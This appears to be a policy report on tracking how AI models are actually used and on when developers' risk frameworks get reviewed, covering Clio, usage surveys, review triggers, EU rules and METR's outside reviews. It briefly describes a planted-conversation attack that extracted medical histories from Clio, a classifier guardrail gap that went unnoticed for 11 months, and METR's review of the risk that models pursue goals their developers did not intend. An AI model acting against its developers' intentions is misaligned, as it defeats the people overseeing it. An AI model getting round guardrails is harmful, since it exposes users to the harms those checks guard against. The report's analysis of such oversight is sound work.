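An organisation's inventory of declared uses leaves out uses that staff don't report. The OpenAI figures suggest that there could be many of these. The 716 million work-related messages a day in June 2025 all came from consumer accounts, which individuals generally manage themselves. Some of these people were self-employed or had permission, but employers would not see the others' conversations in their own systems.

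Employers can survey their staff about undeclared AI use, but people may not admit to breaking a rule. A technique called randomised response gives them some protection. Each person secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" was due to the coin, but the employer can still estimate how many staff use AI without declaring it. If 600 of 1,000 staff answer "yes", about 500 did so because of the coin. The other 100 are a fifth of the roughly 500 who answered truthfully, so the estimate is about 20%. The margin of error is about six percentage points either way, roughly twice what it would be if everyone answered a direct question honestly.

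A survey like this shows how widespread undeclared use is, but not what people use AI for. To find that out, the employer would have to ask further anonymous questions about specific tasks, such as ranking job applicants.

Surveys by developers have a different weakness, because their respondents may not resemble the people an evaluator wants to know about. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 people and linked their answers to their use of Claude. Only 12% of respondents were women, and around 30% worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers. The survey is good evidence about regular users of Claude but weak evidence about staff at a typical ministry or bank.

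### Health questions, from first signs to a new product

Health questions show how long a response can take even when a use is easy to see.

| Date | Event | Months since launch |
|---|---|---:|
| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | 0 |
| May 2024 | Earliest messages in OpenAI's study, which has a category for health | 18 |
| September 2025 | OpenAI publishes the study | 34 |
| January 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health | 38 |
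| August 2026 | The FDA asks for comments on generative AI in medical devices | 45 |

OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for health questions just over three years after ChatGPT's launch and 20 months after the earliest messages in its study, though the dates do not prove that the study led to the product. US regulation was slower still, since the FDA's paper set no policy. This is a slow response to a use that millions of people had adopted. A dedicated product is also not necessarily safe, since ChatGPT Health performed poorly on emergency cases.

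Anthropic responded much faster to a use it had introduced itself. In October 2024 it released a model that could operate a computer desktop. Staff ran Clio on conversations in which Claude did this, and used the results to refine safety measures and act against accounts that broke the rules. Tamkin and colleagues reported these changes in December, so they took about two months at most. Anthropic knew when the new use would begin and which conversations to examine, whereas a developer gets no notice when people start asking a general chatbot about chest pain.

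OpenAI began responding to the risks of using ChatGPT for emotional support before published data could show the scale of the problem. BGR's *What Do People Use ChatGPT For?* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI was developing parental controls for ChatGPT. The study published that month excluded users who gave their age as under 18, so its figure of 1.9% for relationships and personal reflection is weak evidence about the young people these controls were meant to protect.

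### Where developers cannot look

When people run a model on their own computers, its developer does not see their conversations with it. If a hospital downloads MedGemma and runs it on its own machines, Google receives no record of what the staff ask. Researchers can use public datasets of conversations, but these have their own biases. WildChat, for example, contains many requests for image-generation prompts, and LMSYS-Chat-1M contains many messages from people testing what a model will say.

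Business use is another large gap. The Clio study, OpenAI's Signals data and the outside groups' research all exclude conversations on business accounts. Anthropic also runs Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but it leaves out certain customers, including trusted organisations whose contracts bar it from retaining their data. Many of the uses that worry regulators, such as screening applicants or assessing loans, probably take place on business accounts, so published studies provide little information about the applications that are most important to evaluate.

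Even when a developer can analyse API traffic, it may not know who the final user is. A request to explain a blood test could come from a doctor, a patient or a student, and the product may send it without identifying which. The severity of a wrong answer depends on who the user is. The deployer is more likely to know this, so a developer that wants to track risk across products has to ask deployers for reports.

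Agents make even complete records harder to interpret. Writing a blog post typically takes 13 rounds of messages in an ordinary Claude chat, but only one human prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An agent told to "fill the vacancy in accounts" might write an advertisement, rank the applicants, search for information about them online and send rejections. Clio would put the whole session in one group, perhaps "recruitment emails", and the ranking could go unnoticed. Classifying each action separately would help, but an assessor would still need to know which actions belonged to the same task.

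### The privacy objection

Critics of this kind of monitoring object that people tell chatbots things they would not want the company to analyse, let alone publish. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that users may find Clio invasive, but reply that it reveals only general patterns. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw text, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions.

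When Anthropic's safety team uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns off two privacy protections, the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic limits who may do this and does not punish users automatically on the basis of Clio's groups, but users have to trust the company to keep to those rules.

The published results may also be less private than they look. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical conversations. Their simulated attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the system. The attacker extracted the person's medical history in up to 65% of cases, almost always correctly. That share fell when Clio analysed more conversations.

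Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. It draws a random sample from a very large number of conversations, announces the sampling period only afterwards, and has staff review the results before release. It also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the data it planned to publish, and they could not. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not consider a malicious researcher, or someone close to one, who knows the study's design and plants conversations. They want a formal guarantee of privacy, but Tamkin and colleagues say this is difficult for a system that produces detailed written descriptions.

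Random sampling is a strong defence in practice. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an attacker who needs 50 planted conversations in the sample would have to create about 50,000. The target's conversation would still have only a 0.1% chance of being sampled. But this protection depends on the sample size and on keeping the study secret, and both could change as more researchers get access.

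Stronger privacy protection also makes new uses harder to see. After the Imperial audit, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users in a group. If the minimum rose from 50 conversations to 500, a use would have to be ten times as common to appear in a sample of the same size. A developer could show the smaller groups only to a few authorised staff and publish broad counts, but regulators and deployers would then depend on the developer to tell them about new uses.

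## How often a risk framework is reviewed and what triggers a review

When an organisation notices a new use, somebody has to check whether the ratings and controls it chose before that use appeared still fit. An internal risk framework should state when this review happens and who does it. The most detailed public examples come from developers of the most advanced models, whose frameworks deal with catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons.

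### The parts of a review

Every review has a trigger, evidence, a decision-maker and possible outcomes. The trigger may be a date, a new model, a test result that reveals a new capability, an incident or a change in how people use the model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Staff experts draft the report from test results, the models' observed behaviour and the controls in place, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards, but they must approve the report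 if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway.

A review can change nothing, change a rating, add a control or stop a release. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, two of the four risks in the company's report were rated worse than before, though neither rose above "low". Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 30 November, announcing a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep pace with development. The policy allows the company to pause even when no commitment requires it.

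Anthropic has a timetable for reviewing a model's risk but not for reviewing the rules for judging that risk. It promises only to update those rules "continually".

### Three developers' frameworks

Anthropic must publish an analysis of a single model between Risk Reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. The second is when it finds that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks than those models did, either by automating research or by acting against its developers' intentions. In the second case, Anthropic has 30 days to publish from the date of the finding, which may come some time after staff begin to use the model.

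The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to review the framework at least once a year. OpenAI must assess each new frontier model before release, and reassess an existing model if the company changes the conditions of deployment so much that the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies, for instance by letting customers train the model further. OpenAI changed its safety rules again in 2026, so the 2025 text is only a partial guide to its current practice.

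In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) and after every three months of further training. In February 2025, the company replaced these fixed intervals with a plan to test its most powerful models regularly, along with any model that showed an exceptional jump in capability.

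| Framework | Stated interval | Events that trigger an assessment | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk Report every three to six months; no date for revising the policy | A significantly more capable public model, or a significantly riskier internal one | Nine, from September 2023 to July 2026 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Review of the framework at least once a year | A new frontier model, or a significant change in deployment conditions | December 2023, April 2025 |
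| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | "Regularly" | An exceptional rise in capability | May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 |

All three frameworks mainly track capabilities. OpenAI's rule on deployment conditions comes closer to tracking use, but it covers only changes that OpenAI makes, so it would not apply if a million more people started asking ChatGPT about chest pain.

Anthropic's policy lists four thresholds under the heading "Capability or usage threshold", and one of them depends partly on use. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results. A model could move towards this threshold without any change in its capabilities if a ministry gave it access to more systems and came to depend on it. But the policy deals only with catastrophic risks, so it would not require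 a review if health advice grew from 1% to 3% of sessions. Anthropic leaves non-catastrophic harms to its usage policy and its research on the effects of AI on society.

### When the rules changed

The changelog in Anthropic's policy shows how often the company has revised it.

| Version | In force from | Days since the last version | Main change |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | First version |
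| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | More flexible tests at longer intervals |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | New thresholds for weapons and AI research |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Complete rewrite, with Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Clearer threshold for automated research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | The trust may request an outside review |
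| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | New wording of the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Threshold for automated research revised again |

Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December. The gaps between versions range from under a month to more than a year, and four of the nine versions were published within five months of the rewrite, mostly to clarify it. No changelog entry gives a change in customers' ordinary use as the reason for a revision.

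Usage policies change more directly in response to applications, as the early history of OpenAI's policy shows. In February 2021, OpenAI clarified that customers could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts. That August, the month it opened Codex to outside developers, it added guidance on code generation. At the time, OpenAI reviewed customers' applications one by one. In October 2022, it stopped making customers wait for approval before launching. On 9 November, three weeks before ChatGPT appeared, it stopped requiring them to register their applications and moved to looking for violations through automated and manual monitoring.

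Customers once had to register any new use with OpenAI, which gave it a simple trigger for a review. Registration could hardly have kept up with the number of uses that followed, but without it, OpenAI had to detect new uses itself.

### Deadlines in European rules

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets firmer dates for signatories that provide models with systemic risk. They need a framework for managing these risks and a Model Report for each model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable.

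| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Assess whether the framework is adequate and the company follows it | Every 12 months, or sooner if there are reasonable grounds for doubt |
| Give the AI Office a new or updated framework | Within five business days of confirming it |
| Update the Model Report for the provider's most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
| First report of a serious incident | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
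| Later reports of the incident | At least every four weeks until the provider resolves it, and a final report within 60 days after that |

A provider must also update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risks. The Code's examples include a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems. The developers' own frameworks largely lack a trigger based on changes in use. The Code's trigger still depends on the provider finding out about the change.

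The AI Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, changes more slowly. The European Commission must assess once a year whether to amend it. The Commission can add a use within one of the eight existing areas unless the Parliament or the Council objects, but a new area would need new legislation. The Commission's first report on whether new areas are needed is due by August 2028, with another every four years after that. A slow timetable suits such a list better than it suits a risk rating, because companies need time to prepare for legal duties and because a use such as hiring belongs on the list whether 1,000 or 64,000 employers use AI for it.

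### What grows between reviews

Suppose the number of times people use a model for some purpose doubles every two months. The growth between one review and the next is:

Growth = 2^(months between reviews ÷ 2)

The table starts from 1,000 uses a day at the first review.

| Interval | Growth | Uses a day at the next review |
|---|---:|---:|
| One month | 1.4-fold | 1,400 |
| Three months | 2.8-fold | 2,800 |
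| Six months | 8-fold | 8,000 |
| Twelve months | 64-fold | 64,000 |

If one use in 100,000 causes serious harm, there would be one case every 100 days at the time of the first review and about two cases every three days a year later.

Few uses keep growing at this rate for long, and a use that already makes up a large share of sessions cannot. But a small use can grow very fast when a deployer opens a product to the public, as the British government did with GOV.UK Chat.

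Reports are also out of date by the time they appear. An Anthropic Risk Report may describe the situation as it was up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may follow six months later. Someone reading a report just before it is replaced could be relying on information that is seven months old. In the example, use would have grown 11-fold in that time.

New models can arrive even faster. Google DeepMind released four in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. At that pace, a quarterly review would have to cover about seven models, and a yearly one about 30, so releases would trigger far more reviews than either schedule. However, retesting each new model for dangerous capabilities would not reveal that the use in the example had grown by 75% over the same seven weeks.

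### Risks that nobody has listed

A developer can review its framework on schedule and still examine the wrong things. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

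Most of the companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Their frameworks focus on categories chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and do not define a process for detecting other threats. A company could review its models every month under such a framework and check only the same few categories each time. Stelling and colleagues look for open-ended red teaming as a remedy, in which testers explore what a model can do without a fixed list of harms. This could uncover an unexpected dangerous ability, but it is less likely to reveal that a harmless-looking use has become risky because many people now depend on it. Detecting that requires evidence about how people actually use the model.

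Vague thresholds cause a related problem. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions, which leaves the company to decide when a trigger has been met.

Companies could improve their risk frameworks a good deal by copying each other. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would still score only 47% for identifying risks, compared with 75% for governance, which covers matters such as who makes decisions and who checks them.

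Stelling and colleagues graded the companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do, and they acknowledge that scoring required judgement. Most of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that also grades developers, and one of them led the earlier work that the criteria are based on. The study predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, so the 34% does not apply to the current version. The low scores for finding unknown risks are more likely than the others to reflect actual practice, because a company that had such a process would have good reason to mention it.

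### Outside checks on one Risk Report

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published several reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports. These reviews show how far outsiders can trust the reports' results. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's August 2026 argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had argued, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

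METR supported the rating but doubted the method behind it. These doubts matter most for later reviews, since the argument that risk is low because capabilities are limited gets weaker with each more capable model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility of sudden changes in capability among its limitations. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is hardly an independent check because the report is about Claude models.

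The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had much better access for a second review, published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. So even informed people can disagree about whether a trigger has been reached. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found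 most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The public could therefore read a full review based on limited access, but not most of the best evidence from the review based on good access.

These checks also take time. METR published its two reviews of the Risk Report 67 and 83 days after the report came out on 14 August. By the second review, the models that existed on 15 July were at least 113 days old, long enough for a use that doubles every two months to grow 3.6-fold. Outside review can still improve a report after publication. When METR (2026) reviewed part of the February report in May, it expected Anthropic to update the public version and prepared an updated review to cover the changes.

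Scheduled reviews and outside readers can both miss a broken control. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company disclosed a gap in a classifier, one of its guardrails, that went unnoticed for 11 months, almost twice the longest interval allowed between Risk Reports. The discovery made its earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons look too favourable. Routinely testing the guardrail with requests it ought to block would have been a more direct way to find the fault than another written assessment.

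### Hurried tests, looser rules and unsettled customers

Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) reported that one round finished three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out can make a model look less capable than it is, though the company thought a large error unlikely. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had led teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods.

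This is good evidence that a short interval can produce worse judgements, even though it comes from a company with an interest in looser deadlines. Anthropic's July 2026 revision dealt with the same pressure by allowing a report to describe the situation up to 30 days earlier, so its staff did not have to add recent developments at short notice.

Staff time matters even more to smaller organisations. The August report ran to 186 pages. Suppose a far simpler review takes 30 working days of staff time. Yearly reviews would then take 30 days each year, quarterly reviews 120 and monthly reviews 360, which is more than a year's work for one and a half people.

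A more serious objection is that each review gives a company the chance to loosen its rules. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reduce the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 separated the steps the company would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry but could not promise to take by itself. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the world could end up less safe, though it adds that this situation has not yet arisen. Anthropic (2026) also presents the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

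Critics saw the new version as a retreat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that it abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied that the changes were necessary for flexibility. The new policy adds a public roadmap of safety goals, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic does not treat these goals as hard commitments. The company still promises to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

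Calvin is right that the company gave up something important, and the company itself cited competition in explaining the change. But this is weak evidence against frequent reviews, because the rewrite came after the second-longest gap between revisions in the policy's history, and the four quick revisions that followed changed much less.

However, small revisions can also matter. The July version specified that the threshold for automated research is not met if overall AI progress stays constant or slows, even if AI tools have made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. This rules out one way of crossing the threshold, and it took effect a week before the date of the models that METR later examined. Anthropic explained that it wants the threshold to capture the start of rapid self-improvement and has found this hard to define. The changelog records this explanation, so readers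 can judge it. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers' commitments had weakened without clear justification. They argue that outsiders cannot tell sensible adaptation from backsliding unless companies log their changes and give reasons.

The law may also encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. A company's lawyers could therefore see every precise commitment as a liability and remove some of them at each revision.

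Frequent changes also disrupt companies that build on a model. When OpenAI clarified its rule on tweet generators in 2021, a customer with such a product had to change it or stop offering it. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its scaling policy on or before the day it takes effect, so customers may get no advance warning. Most customers will never notice a new threshold for biological weapons, but a stricter filter introduced because of it could block legitimate questions in a laboratory's software, and the laboratory would then have to test the software again.

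### Combining dates with triggers

Most of these costs come from the review itself, and counting uses costs much less. An organisation can count often and review only when the count or something else gives it a reason. A fixed review date serves as a backstop in case every trigger fails.

Existing rules combine scheduled reviews with reviews triggered by events. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated improvements from further training. The Code of Practice requires an assessment of the framework after 12 months or when there are reasonable grounds for doubt, whichever comes first.

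The same design would work for an organisation with 200 uses. Suppose it reviews each use once a year, and sooner if the volume has doubled since the last review. If five uses double every two months and the rest are stable, it would carry out 225 reviews a year, 30 of the fast-growing uses and 195 of the others. Reviewing every use quarterly would take 800. The organisation would also review the fast-growing uses more often than quarterly, so each would only double between reviews instead of growing 2.8-fold. This assumes the organisation notices the doubling at once. If it took two months to notice and decide, the use would have grown fourfold.

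One way to deal with such delays is the alert threshold in Google DeepMind's framework, which is set low enough to give warning before a model can reach a dangerous level of capability between rounds of tests. An organisation could set a similar threshold for the number of sessions in each use. Suppose its controls for health advice, including the staff who check flagged answers, can handle 80,000 sessions a month, and sessions double every two months. If it counts them every six months, it has to act at 10,000, because the number could reach 80,000 before the next count. If it counts them every month, it can wait until about 57,000. Counting more often therefore lets the organisation avoid reviewing many uses that would never have become a problem.

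A risk framework needs a review when a use that could cause rare but severe harm first appears, because usage volume is a poor trigger in such cases. If a hospital starts using a drafting tool for drug doses, for example, the review should not wait for that use to double. Serious incidents and new dangerous capabilities should also trigger a review.

Changes to the rules could follow a different timetable from changes to the ratings. An organisation could tighten a control as soon as it finds a danger, but loosen one only at a scheduled review, with published reasons and notice to the companies that build on its model. This would make it harder to drop a safeguard when a competitor releases a new product. Anthropic's board must approve every change to its scaling policy, in consultation with the trust, but the procedure is the same whether the change makes the policy stricter or looser.
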